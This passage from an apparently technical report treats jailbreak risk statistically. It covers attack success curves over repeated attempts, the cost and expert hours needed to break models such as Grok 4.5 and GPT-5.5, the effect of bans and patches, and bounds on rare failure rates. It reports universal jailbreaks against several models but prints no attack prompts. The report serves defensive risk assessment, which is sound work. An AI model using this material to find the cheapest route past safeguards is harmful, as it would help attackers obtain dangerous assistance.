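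| Attempts per request | ASR with α = 0.4, β = 4 | ASR if every request had the average rate | Average success rate on the requests still unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 61.4% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 99.99% | 0.38% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | almost 100% | 0.04% |

The third column also gives the chance of at least one success for an attacker who picks a new request at random for each attempt, a case that Feng and colleagues treat separately. For failure C, an attacker who made one attempt on each of 1,000 different targets would have a 63% chance of at least one leak, compared with 0.2% for 1,000 attempts on a single target. Anyone reporting a success curve therefore has to state whether the attacker can change targets.

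The version of SABER that usually performed best is the anchored estimator, which starts from the measured ASR after *n* attempts and uses the fit only for α:

ASR@*N* ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@*n*) × (*n*/*N*)^α

In the example, 26.4% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts. The estimator multiplies this by (100/1,000)^0.4, or 0.398, to predict that 10.5% will be unbroken after 1,000 attempts. That is an ASR of 89.5%, almost exactly the true value.

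Feng and colleagues tested the method on 12 combinations of three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests to establish the true curves, then applied SABER to only 100 attempts per request. Its predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a baseline that put each request's observed rate into the formula. The baseline is easy to beat because it predicts zero chance of success for any request with no successes in 100 attempts. In SABER's worst case, the true ASR was 88.6%, SABER predicted 82.5% and the baseline predicted 67.0%.

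SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to break a given share of requests. Using data from 200 attempts per request, it predicted that one attack would break 95% of requests after about 466 attempts, and the true number was 484. For another attack, it predicted 382, and the true number was 320.

These are good results for modest extrapolations, but the Beta distribution is only an approximation. It passed a statistical check in nine of the 12 combinations, and SABER underestimated the ASR more often than it overestimated it. The Beta distribution also gives every request some chance of success, so its curve always climbs towards 100%. Failure C, where almost every target is unbreakable, requires an extension that Feng and colleagues describe. The extension gives a fixed share of requests a success rate of zero, so the curve levels off below 100%.

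A cruder method is to draw a straight line through the measured curve on logarithmic scales and extend it. Kazdan and colleagues, who also use a Beta distribution, point out that a power law may appear only after many attempts. For example, if the unbroken share after *N* attempts is 0.99/*N* + 0.01/*N*^0.1, the first term dominates early on. A line through the values at one and ten attempts then predicts that 0.013% of requests will be unbroken after 10,000. The true figure is 0.41%, about 30 times as high, because the second term shrinks more slowly and is by then the larger one.

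Kazdan and colleagues recommend making most test attempts on the hardest requests, because a forecast for many attempts is nearly the same whether an easy request succeeds 25% or 75% of the time. If testers knew the success rates in advance, a simple estimator would need the most test attempts on requests with a rate of about 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of attempts being forecast. For a forecast of 1,000 attempts, that rate is about one in 2,000. The strategy clearly helped on simulated data with a few very hard requests, but its benefit was difficult to isolate on real data.

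### The dispute over the power law

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the ASR doesn't follow a fixed power law. In its model, the logarithms of the success rates follow a bell curve, which makes extremely low rates rarer than under a Beta distribution. The exponent therefore keeps rising with more attempts instead of settling at α. In one set of measurements, it rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to above 2 after somewhere between 100 and 1,000.

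Biroli tested the forecasts on two open Qwen models, with 400 harmful requests and up to 10,000 attempts on each. Both methods used data from the first 100 attempts. Beyond 100 attempts, Biroli's predictions of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of 1.2, while the Beta predictions were off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. Biroli's predictions were still more accurate under a stricter judge. Biroli's full model has five parameters, but this curve depends essentially on two, the average and spread of the logarithms, so extra flexibility probably doesn't explain the greater accuracy.

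SABER's tendency to underestimate the ASR is consistent with Biroli's account, because a rising exponent would cause underestimates. But the disagreement matters mainly for long forecasts. On the smaller Qwen model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and after that the unbroken share was below 0.1%. On the larger model, they diverged within a few hundred attempts.

Researchers also disagree about the end of the curve. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan reported that the power law eventually gives way to a faster, exponential decline. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of test requests. The invented set of 1,000 requests behaves the same way. After 3,000 attempts, the single hardest request accounts for most of the expected number of unbroken requests. The next tenfold increase in attempts divides that number by 24 instead of 10, and the one after that leaves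 practically none. When Biroli recalculated the curve for random subsets of the test requests, the curves for smaller subsets turned exponential sooner. Llama 3 8B may have departed from the power law for the same reason, since 159 requests might be too few to include one that the model almost always refuses.

More attempts per request would help to settle these questions. On a log-log plot, the share of requests still unbroken eventually follows a straight line under a fixed power law, steepens gradually under Biroli's model, and levels off if some requests are truly unbreakable. A sudden plunge could come from either the model or the size of the test set. Adding requests of the same kind would show which, because a plunge caused by a small test set should move to a higher number of attempts.

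Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that *n* attempts per request generally can't determine the curve beyond *n*, even with an unlimited number of requests. One of their examples compares success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 with success rates limited to a finite set of values. With 64 attempts per request, both distributions produce exactly the same pattern of successes, but the unbroken share follows a power law in the first case and eventually falls exponentially in the second.

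Singh and Singh measured the size of this uncertainty with Brown and colleagues' public data, which has 10,000 attempts per problem. From the full data, they estimated that Llama 3 70B would leave 3.1% of 128 mathematics problems unsolved after 1,000 attempts at each. Results from 16 attempts per problem would be compatible with any share from 0.003% to 7.6%, while 64 attempts would narrow the range to 3.08% to 3.19%. Both ranges assume the tester knows exactly how often each number of successes occurs, so a real test would leave more uncertainty.

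A Beta fit can also overestimate or underestimate the share of problems left unsolved. For two sets of results on these mathematics problems, it overestimated the share unsolved after 1,000 attempts by about a third to two-fifths. For a set of easier school problems, its prediction was less than 1/85 of the correct value, because one unusually hard problem accounted for nearly all of the unsolved share.

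These findings qualify Feng and colleagues' advice on how to divide test attempts among requests. In their simulation with 10,000 attempts, making about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests gave the most precise estimate of α. That split is efficient if the rates follow a Beta distribution, but ten attempts per request are a poor test of whether they do.

Singh and Singh also give a range that holds however the rates are distributed. If a share *q* of requests is unbroken after *n* attempts, the share unbroken after *N* attempts is between *q*^(*N*/*n*) and *q*. In the α = 0.4 example, 26.4% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts, so the ASR after 1,000 could be from 73.6% to almost 100%. The full counts of successes would narrow this range, but much of the precision in SABER's forecast of 89.5% comes from the shape it assumes for the distribution of rates.

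### When curves cross

If each failure has the same success rate on every target, the failure with the higher rate is more likely after any number of attempts, but if rates vary between targets, a failure that is less likely on the first attempt can become more likely after several. Suppose failure B had a rate of 0.05% instead of 0.1%. C would be more likely on the first attempt, with a 0.1% chance of a leak. After four attempts B would be slightly more likely, and after 1,000 it would have a 39% chance, compared with 0.2% for C.

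Feng and colleagues found a real example in two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM and text augmentation. Their fitted distributions imply that a single attempt succeeds about 27% of the time on average for ADV-LLM and 15% for text augmentation. Text augmentation overtakes ADV-LLM within 15 attempts, and after 1,000 it has succeeded on 93% of the requests, against 75% for ADV-LLM. The fitted α and β for ADV-LLM are both below 1, so its success rates cluster near 0 and 1. Like failure C, though less extremely, it works reliably on some requests and hardly ever on others.

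A single likelihood rating can't represent such curves. On the risk team's scale, C rates 2 for likelihood however many attempts the attacker makes against one target. B rates 2 after one or ten attempts, 3 after 100 and 5 after 1,000. With an impact rating of 4, B's score rises from 8 to 12 and then to 20, although the model hasn't changed. If two curves cross, any fixed ranking by likelihood is wrong for some number of attempts.

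If a team knows roughly how persistent its attackers are, it could avoid the problem by choosing one number of attempts and reading both curves there. Otherwise, a report should give the chance of at least one success after several numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Nguyen and colleagues recommend such curves and advise testing the plain requests with the same number of attempts, to separate the effect of an attack from the effect of extra tries. If some attempts take much more effort than others, it may be better to plot the chance of success against total effort than against the number of attempts.

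The report also has to define success over several attempts. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if every attempt on it succeeds, which measures how reliable an attack is. The share of requests counted as broken falls as the number of attempts rises, and this can reverse the ranking of two failures. With two attempts, the share is 0.0001% for failure B and 0.05% for failure C.

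Finally, readers need to know which points on the curve are measurements and which are forecasts. Singh and Singh recommend reporting direct estimates, assumption-free ranges and model forecasts separately. For failure B, the entry might read: "Against one target, the measured chance of at least one leak was 0.1% for one attempt, 1.0% for ten and 9.5% for 100. For 1,000 independent attempts, the chance is between 9.5% and 63%. The upper figure applies if every target is equally vulnerable."

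The range for C after 1,000 attempts is 0.2% to 2.0%, which doesn't overlap with B's. So 100 attempts per target would be enough to rank B above C at 1,000 attempts, without assuming anything about the shape of either curve. But the test would have to cover several thousand targets to measure C's curve reliably, because only one target in 500 ever leaks.

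## Turning attacker effort into likelihood

A success curve gives the chance that one attacker succeeds with a given amount of effort. To estimate what will happen over a year, a risk team also needs to know how many attackers will try and how much effort each will spend.

### One hundred attackers

Suppose a share *f*(*b*) of the attackers make *b* attempts each, and *S*(*b*) is the value of the success curve at *b* attempts. The average attacker's chance of success is the curve averaged over the distribution of budgets:

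average chance of success = sum of *f*(*b*) × *S*(*b*) over all budgets *b*

Multiplying an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once by the number of attackers gives the expected number who succeed. Failure B has a 0.1% chance per attempt. Suppose 100 attackers each go after a different target. Ninety give up after 10 attempts each, and the other ten make 1,000 each.

| | Attackers | Attempts each | Chance of success each | Expected successes |
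|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 90 | 10 | 1.0% | 0.9 |
| Persistent | 10 | 1,000 | 63.2% | 6.3 |
| All | 100 | 109 on average | 7.2% on average | 7.2 |

The ten persistent attackers supply nearly 88% of the successes. Another 90 casual attackers would add only 0.9 successes, while another ten persistent ones would add 6.3. Treating every attacker as making the average of 109 attempts gives each a 10.3% chance of success, or 10.3 successes across all 100 attackers instead of 7.2. This overestimates the total because the persistent attackers' later attempts add less to their chance of success than their early ones.

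In failure C, very few targets ever leak, but those few leak easily. The same 100 attackers would have only 0.2 expected successes in total. Casual attackers would account for 90% of that total, because ten attempts are almost always enough to break a target that can be broken at all.

### Calls, computation and expert hours

The budget *b* can be measured in units other than attempts. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts calls to the model under attack, because every attack needs them and anyone can count them. A service can also restrict calls through rate limits and account suspensions.

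He and colleagues compared 11 attacks with up to 100 calls per request. On Llama 3.1 8B, one attack had a higher success rate than another after five calls (60.5% versus 43.5%) but a lower one after 100 (91.5% versus 96.0%). Casual and persistent attackers would therefore prefer different attacks, so *S*(*b*) should describe the best attack available at each budget. The automated attack that needed the fewest calls to the target, 3.9 on average, made heavy use of a second model to prepare its prompts. An attacker who wanted to avoid notice might choose it, but one short of computing power might not.

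*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures effort in computation instead. The idea comes from classical security, where a system's work factor is the computational effort an adversary must spend to breach it. The paper's main measure is the average computation per request needed to succeed on half the requests. From the smallest to the largest of three Qwen2.5 models, this rose 20-fold for an attack that uses a lot of computation but only 2.8-fold for one that uses little. Since attackers can choose the less demanding attack, the 2.8-fold increase is a better indication of how much protection the larger model offers.

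Computation was hardly an obstacle in either case. The more computation-heavy attack took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or one to three minutes per request. These were small open models, and outsiders generally can't measure how much computation a company's closed model uses.

Government testers often report attacker effort in hours of expert work. The UK AI Security Institute has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested, but the time required varies widely. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team (its simulated attackers), describes a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Subject matter made a similar difference, with 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

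In 2026 the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, its experts found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* adds that they took six hours to develop it.

A time like this is one point on the success curve of one unusually skilled team. Another team might have needed two hours or twenty. Converting hours into attempts also requires a log of what the experts did. In a different test, described in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute's team used software to send thousands of prompts before the model complied.

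### What it costs to break a model

A cost in money can in principle include both computation and labour. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, launched a leaderboard in July 2026 that ranks models by the cost of breaking them. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, combined 67 known techniques into 1,500 candidate jailbreaks. They generated 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500.

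They looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning ones that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. The five domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they first tried each candidate on eight requests per domain. Those that worked on at least half of these went on to 24 others, and those that passed again went on to the full set of 72.

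| | Universal jailbreaks found (random, expert) | Average spending per jailbreak found | Estimated cost of finding one, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63, 385 | $58 | $102 to $206; biological over $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18, 231 | $278 | $307 to $581; biological over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0, 0 | None found | Over $14,200 in all five |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0, 0 | None found | Over $14,200 in all five |

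Both cost columns assume a random search. The first divides what FAR.AI spent by the number of jailbreaks it found. The second estimates what an attacker who needs only one jailbreak would spend, including about 100 tests to confirm that it works reliably, and adjusts for near-duplicates. For Grok's cyber domain, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 by the first measure, while the second gives $206.

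The announcement also wrongly describes the $58 attack as working across every domain tested. The $58 figure covers jailbreaks that are universal in at least one domain, and Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The team can turn an average cost into a rough success curve. If candidates are independent and the average cost is $206, an attacker who spends $100 has about a 38% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, and one who spends $500 has about a 91% chance. The team could then average this curve over attackers' budgets.

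The figures over $14,200 are lower bounds. If none of *n* random candidates works, we can be 95% confident that the share of all such candidates that would work is below about 3/*n*. An attacker would have to try at least *n*/3 candidates on average. Testing more candidates without a success would raise the bound, even though the model hadn't changed. Since the bound is the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it can't show which of them is harder to break.

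The bound also applies only to this kind of search. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, though they expect such attacks to work better against the strongest models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that someone has found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks. This is consistent with the leaderboard, but it makes "none found" a poor basis for entering a likelihood of zero.

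For the two weaker models, the dollar figures may be too high for a skilled attacker. Of the random candidates, 6.3% were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 1.8% for Gemini, compared with 77% and 46% of the expert's candidates. But the figures cover only the price of model calls and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. At an assumed $200 an hour, the six hours that experts spent on GPT-5.5 would cost $1,200 in labour. The figures are therefore more reliable for ranking models than as actual prices. Changing the assumptions moved the estimates severalfold but left Grok cheapest to jailbreak, Gemini next and the other two most expensive.

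For some harms, the relevant effort is what it takes to get help from the weakest model an attacker can use. Someone who wants help with a weapon can switch from Claude to Grok, so strong safeguards on one model may do little to reduce their chance of getting help somewhere. Failure B is different because an attacker can reach the customer records only through the company's own agent.

### When successes come early

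Persistent attackers matter less if most successes come on the first few tries. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. In an automated search of up to three steps, about half of the successes came at the first step (247 of 477 against Claude Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Claude Fable 5.1). These shares are approximate because the totals differ from the 393 and 685 successes that a panel of five AI judges confirmed.

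Franco's conclusion that extra computation brings an attacker diminishing returns holds within three steps, but it is weak evidence about an attacker who makes hundreds of attempts. One would also expect early successes when some requests are easier than others, and the Opus 4.6 results reported by VentureBeat show that later attempts can still add a great deal.

Extra effort also helps attackers more against some models than others. A simpler attack that made one attempt and didn't react to the model's replies succeeded on 0.42% of requests to Fable 5, compared with 5.02% for the search. Against Fable 5.1, the figures were 7.63% and 8.75%. The mix of casual and persistent attackers would therefore change the likelihood considerably for Fable 5 but, over this range of effort, hardly at all for Fable 5.1. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the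 difference.

Some researchers build effort into the success rate itself. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, published in October, reason that each extra call gives the service another chance to notice the attack. Their step-discounted metric gives an unsuccessful attack 0 and a successful one:

score = 1 − 0.2 × (extra calls ÷ maximum extra calls)²

A success on the first call scores 1, one halfway through the budget scores 0.95, and one on the last permitted call scores 0.8. The average over all requests replaces the ordinary attack success rate (ASR). For one attack on a small open model, the ASR was 54% and this average was 45.3%. Another attack always used its full budget of 20 rounds, so its average was 0.8 times the ASR on all three models and gave no information about when the successes came.

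The discount is useful for comparing attacks but can't serve as a likelihood, because the 0.2 is a chosen value rather than a measured chance of detection. If a service caught an attacker on 1% of calls, an attack that needed 20 calls would have an 83% chance of succeeding before detection, and one that needed 250 would have an 8% chance. The metric scores both at 0.8 if each succeeds on the last call of its budget. Menon and Cheng sensibly recommend reporting the ordinary ASR next to the discounted one.

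### Detection, bans and patches

Laboratory tests usually let the attacker keep trying under constant conditions, but a live service can respond. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, and has improved its safeguards to take better account of a user's earlier conversations. An attacker's hundredth attempt may therefore be less likely to succeed than the first, which would violate the repeated-attempts formula's assumption that the chance of success stays constant.

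Account bans can have a large effect even if each attempt is unlikely to trigger one. Suppose the company bans an attacker after 1% of failed attempts against failure B. The chance of ever succeeding is then:

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 9.1%

That is the limit no matter how long the attacker is willing to continue. Together, the ten persistent attackers now have 0.9 expected successes instead of 6.3. The casual attackers are barely affected, because most of them give up before the company notices them. Total expected successes fall from 7.2 to about 1.8.

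This protection depends on keeping banned attackers out. Someone who can open ten accounts in turn has a 61% chance of succeeding, nearly as high as with no bans. Accounts are then the scarce resource, so the team should express attackers' budgets in accounts. Bans don't protect a model whose weights anyone can download, because an attacker can run a private copy. Davies reports that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

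A patch can stop an attack from working for anyone. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Anthropic restored access to Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026, after addressing the jailbreak that had led to its suspension. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. But many companies offer no suitable way to report one. Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Even when a company responds, outsiders may not know whether the fix worked. For example, a configuration problem kept the UK institute from verifying OpenAI's fix for GPT-5.5.

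A model update can make attacks more or less likely to succeed, which makes old measurements unreliable. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, the share of requests refused rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But in Franco's study, the combined success rate of the two attacks used on every model rose from 2.72% for Fable 5 to 8.19% for its successor.

### When one attacker's method reaches the rest

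The calculation for 100 attackers also assumes that they work separately. If one of them publishes a reliable method, the others no longer have to find one themselves. For example, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek's previous model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and that low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested.

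Suppose a published method raised the success rate for failure B from 0.1% to 50% per attempt. Ten attempts would then almost always be enough, so nearly all 100 attackers would succeed, including the casual ones. If there were a 10% chance of this happening at the start of the year, with no patch, the expected number of successes would be:

0.9 × 7.2 + 0.1 × 99.9 = 16.5

But the company would usually have about seven successes a year and occasionally about a hundred, so a year with 16 or 17 would never be typical. Adding more attackers to the calculation doesn't smooth this out, because one event changes the odds for all of them.

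Even with bans, the chance of at least one success in the year is 84%, so all these cases get the top likelihood rating of 5 in the risk team's matrix.

### Measured inputs and guesses

The inputs to these calculations vary greatly in quality.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Success curve up to the number of attempts tested | Measured, for particular attacks, settings and a particular judge |
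| Number and price of model calls | Measured |
| Expert hours to a first success | Measured, but often only once per model |
| Cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Modelled from measured success rates and prices |
| Number of attackers and their budgets | Guessed, with some help from a service's logs |
| Chance of detection per attempt | Guessed, unless the company tests its own monitoring |
| Time until a patch | Guessed, since companies rarely publish it |
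| Chance that someone publishes a method | Guessed |

The answer can easily depend mainly on the guesses. If the success rate and the 90 casual attackers stay the same and nobody is banned, one persistent attacker would give 1.5 expected successes and thirty would give about 20. It also matters how many attempts each persistent attacker makes. If ten of them made 100 attempts each, the total would be 1.8, and if they made 3,000 each, it would be 10.4.

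A company can improve some of these guesses by counting the suspicious accounts in its records and the attempts each one makes. These counts miss unnoticed attackers, and they make one person with ten accounts look like ten casual attackers. Reporting the chance of success for each budget separately from the assumed number of attackers is safer, because someone with better information can then redo the calculation without repeating the test.

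## What a test can show about rare failures

Testers often finish a test without seeing a failure. The measured rate is 0%, but the true rate may well be higher, and a risk team still has to enter a likelihood. Which failure rates the team can rule out depends on how many attempts the testers made and how closely those attempts resemble real use.

### Exact intervals and the rule of three

If a model fails with the same probability on every attempt and the attempts are independent, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count. The exact 95% confidence interval, or Clopper-Pearson interval, uses this distribution to find the range of failure rates that could plausibly have produced the observed count. Its upper limit is the rate at which a count that low or lower would have only a 2.5% chance, and its lower limit is the rate at which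 a count that high or higher would have the same chance.

Anthropic reported that, on four of 328 prompts, Claude 2 gave a reply that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for that rate. Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt but counted prompts rather than replies, so a reader can't work out the rate per reply, which is the rate users experience.

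If there are no failures in *n* attempts, the lower limit is zero and testers usually want only an upper one. They can find it by setting the chance of a clean run to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

This shortcut is called the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a run with no failures puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.57%, or one in 174. A run of 2,100 prompts with no failures lowers the limit to 0.14%.

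The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, the test would have found at least one failure at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on which rates were plausible before the test. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that for rare failures the lower limit usually stays at zero unless the test is extremely large, so the interval often can't establish that the failure exists.

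### A "rare" rating after a clean run

The table gives Kaur's figures for the chance that a test misses a failure completely.

| True failure rate | 520 attempts | 2,100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

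If a failure occurs in 0.1% of attempts, a test with 520 attempts would miss it 59% of the time. If a company ran the test twice and reported only the better result, it would report no failures 84% of the time.

The customer-service company gives a likelihood rating of 1 to failure rates below 0.01% and 2 to rates from 0.01% to 1%. After 520 clean attempts, failure B (the data leak with the same rate on every target) could belong in either band. Its impact rating is 4, so its score could be 4 (moderate risk) or 8 (high risk). The team would need about 30,000 clean attempts to justify the lower likelihood rating.

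The clean test is compatible with a true failure rate of zero, which would make the expected loss zero. It is also compatible with a rate of 0.57%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 99.7% chance of causing a leak, and the expected loss is almost $500,000. Calling the failure "rare" would therefore describe the test result rather than the risk.

Volume matters in the same way for failures that could happen in any conversation. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries for a first estimate of total failures, assuming independent queries and fixed conditions. A rate of 0.57% over the company's 1,000,000 conversations would mean about 5,700 failures a year.

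Comparing two versions of a system takes more attempts than showing that one version's rate is low. Kaur calculates that a team needs about 3,700 prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting that a repair has halved a 1% failure rate.

### How far a clean run should shift the odds

A confidence interval doesn't show how much a result should change someone's mind. To measure that, Kaur compares an unsafe model, which fails at rate *p*₁, with an acceptable one, which fails at a lower rate *p*₀. The likelihood ratio is the chance of the result if the model is unsafe divided by its chance if the model is acceptable. For a clean run of *n* prompts:

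likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*₁) ÷ (1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ

The new odds that the model is unsafe are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. Suppose the odds start even and 520 prompts produce no failures. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the probability that the model is unsafe falls from 50% to about 7%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%. Even if they were 0.1% and zero, the ratio would be 0.59.

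The next table shows how many clean prompts each standard requires. Like the example, it assumes the acceptable model fails half as often as the unsafe one.

| Standard for a clean run | Unsafe rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Has under a 5% chance if the model is unsafe | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
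| Cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How strong the evidence from a test needs to be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If releasing an unsafe model would do 100 times as much harm as delaying a safe one, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the test, then a test with no failures justifies release only if it cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by more than a hundredfold.

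Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the most that one result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. With at most 100,000 prompts, a clean run can't halve the odds if the unsafe rate is below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. For failures that rare, Kaur wants companies to present other evidence of safety instead of larger benchmarks.

The limit of 100,000 is an assumption, and a limit ten times higher would lower the boundary tenfold. Feng and colleagues have already exceeded it in total attempts, with 10,000 on each of 159 requests, or about 1.6 million. But those attempts are much weaker evidence about other requests than attempts on 1.6 million different requests would be.

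By Kaur's calculation, one observed failure is stronger evidence than a clean run of *n* prompts only if the unsafe rate is below about 0.69/*n*, which is 0.13% for 520 prompts, though people tend to assume it always is. The table shows how each result changes the odds that the model is unsafe.

| Unsafe rate, acceptable rate | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 0.5% | divides the odds by 13.7 | divides the odds by 6.8 |
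| 0.2%, 0.1% | divides the odds by 1.7 | multiplies the odds by 1.2 |
| 0.1%, 0.05% | divides the odds by 1.3 | multiplies the odds by 1.5 |
| 0.01%, 0.005% | divides the odds by 1.03 | multiplies the odds by 1.9 |

Kaur emphasises that if an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts, a clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure, measured on a logarithmic scale. This comparison can mislead because both results favour the acceptable model at that rate. An unsafe model would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so one failure is fewer than expected. A single failure counts against the model, yet carries less evidence than a clean run, only when the unsafe rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

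A failure that testers can reproduce also proves that the model is capable of it. No clean run could prove the opposite.

### Attempts that are not independent

All these calculations assume that attempts are independent. But test sets often contain groups of similar requests, and a model that refuses one request in a group will probably refuse the others too.

Failure C, where 0.2% of targets leak on half of all attempts and the rest never do, is an extreme case. A test with one attempt on each of 520 targets would miss it 59% of the time, the same as for B. A test with ten attempts on each of 52 targets would miss it 90% of the time, because it would probably include no vulnerable target. A test with all 520 attempts on one target would miss it 99.8% of the time.

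Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research:

effective number of attempts = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*]

Here *m* is the average size of a family and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same family. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of just 0.1, 520 prompts give about as much information as 274 independent ones. For C the correlation is about 0.5, so ten attempts on each of 52 targets give about as much information as 95 independent attempts. The correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends also reporting an interval from a statistical model that allows for the correlation.

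*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, in which NIST, the US standards agency, announced a technical report in February 2026, makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider uncertainty interval because the benchmark contains only a sample of that population. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly in general. Similarly, sending 520 requests a hundred times each would give precise failure rates for those requests but leave considerable uncertainty about all the others.

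### Estimating rates too low to observe

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that ordinary sampling is computationally infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. By the rule of three, lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a billion would take three billion attempts without a failure.

Importance sampling needs far fewer attempts than testing the original model directly. Testers sample replies from an altered copy of the model that fails much more often, then weight each failure by how much less likely the original is to produce that reply. For example, suppose 100 of 500 replies from the copy are failures, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to produce each of them. The estimated failure rate for the original is 100/500 ÷ 2,000, or 0.01%.

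Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested this method on five small open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around 0.01%, and they generally needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as ordinary testing. They also found that Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 requests when they took only its most likely reply, but gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% when they sampled 10,000 replies per request. Some of that increase may be due to false positives by the judge.

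The method requires the model's weights, so a company that rents access to someone else's model can't use it. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the altered copy by sampling only from the original. They periodically shift effort towards the unfinished replies that look most likely to end in a failure. But they pick those replies using signals from inside the model, which customers usually can't see either.

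### Forecasting the worst request

Importance sampling estimates the failure rate of a known request. It can't find a dangerous request that the test doesn't contain. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to forecast how dangerous the worst request will be in a much larger set. It relies on a request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour, even if no reply in the test did. The forecast takes four steps:

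1. Draw a few hundred test requests from the same source as the requests in real use.
2. Estimate each request's elicitation probability, *p*.
3. Convert the ten highest probabilities to scores, −ln(−ln *p*), and plot each score against the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten points and extend it to a rarer level, such as one request in 90,000.

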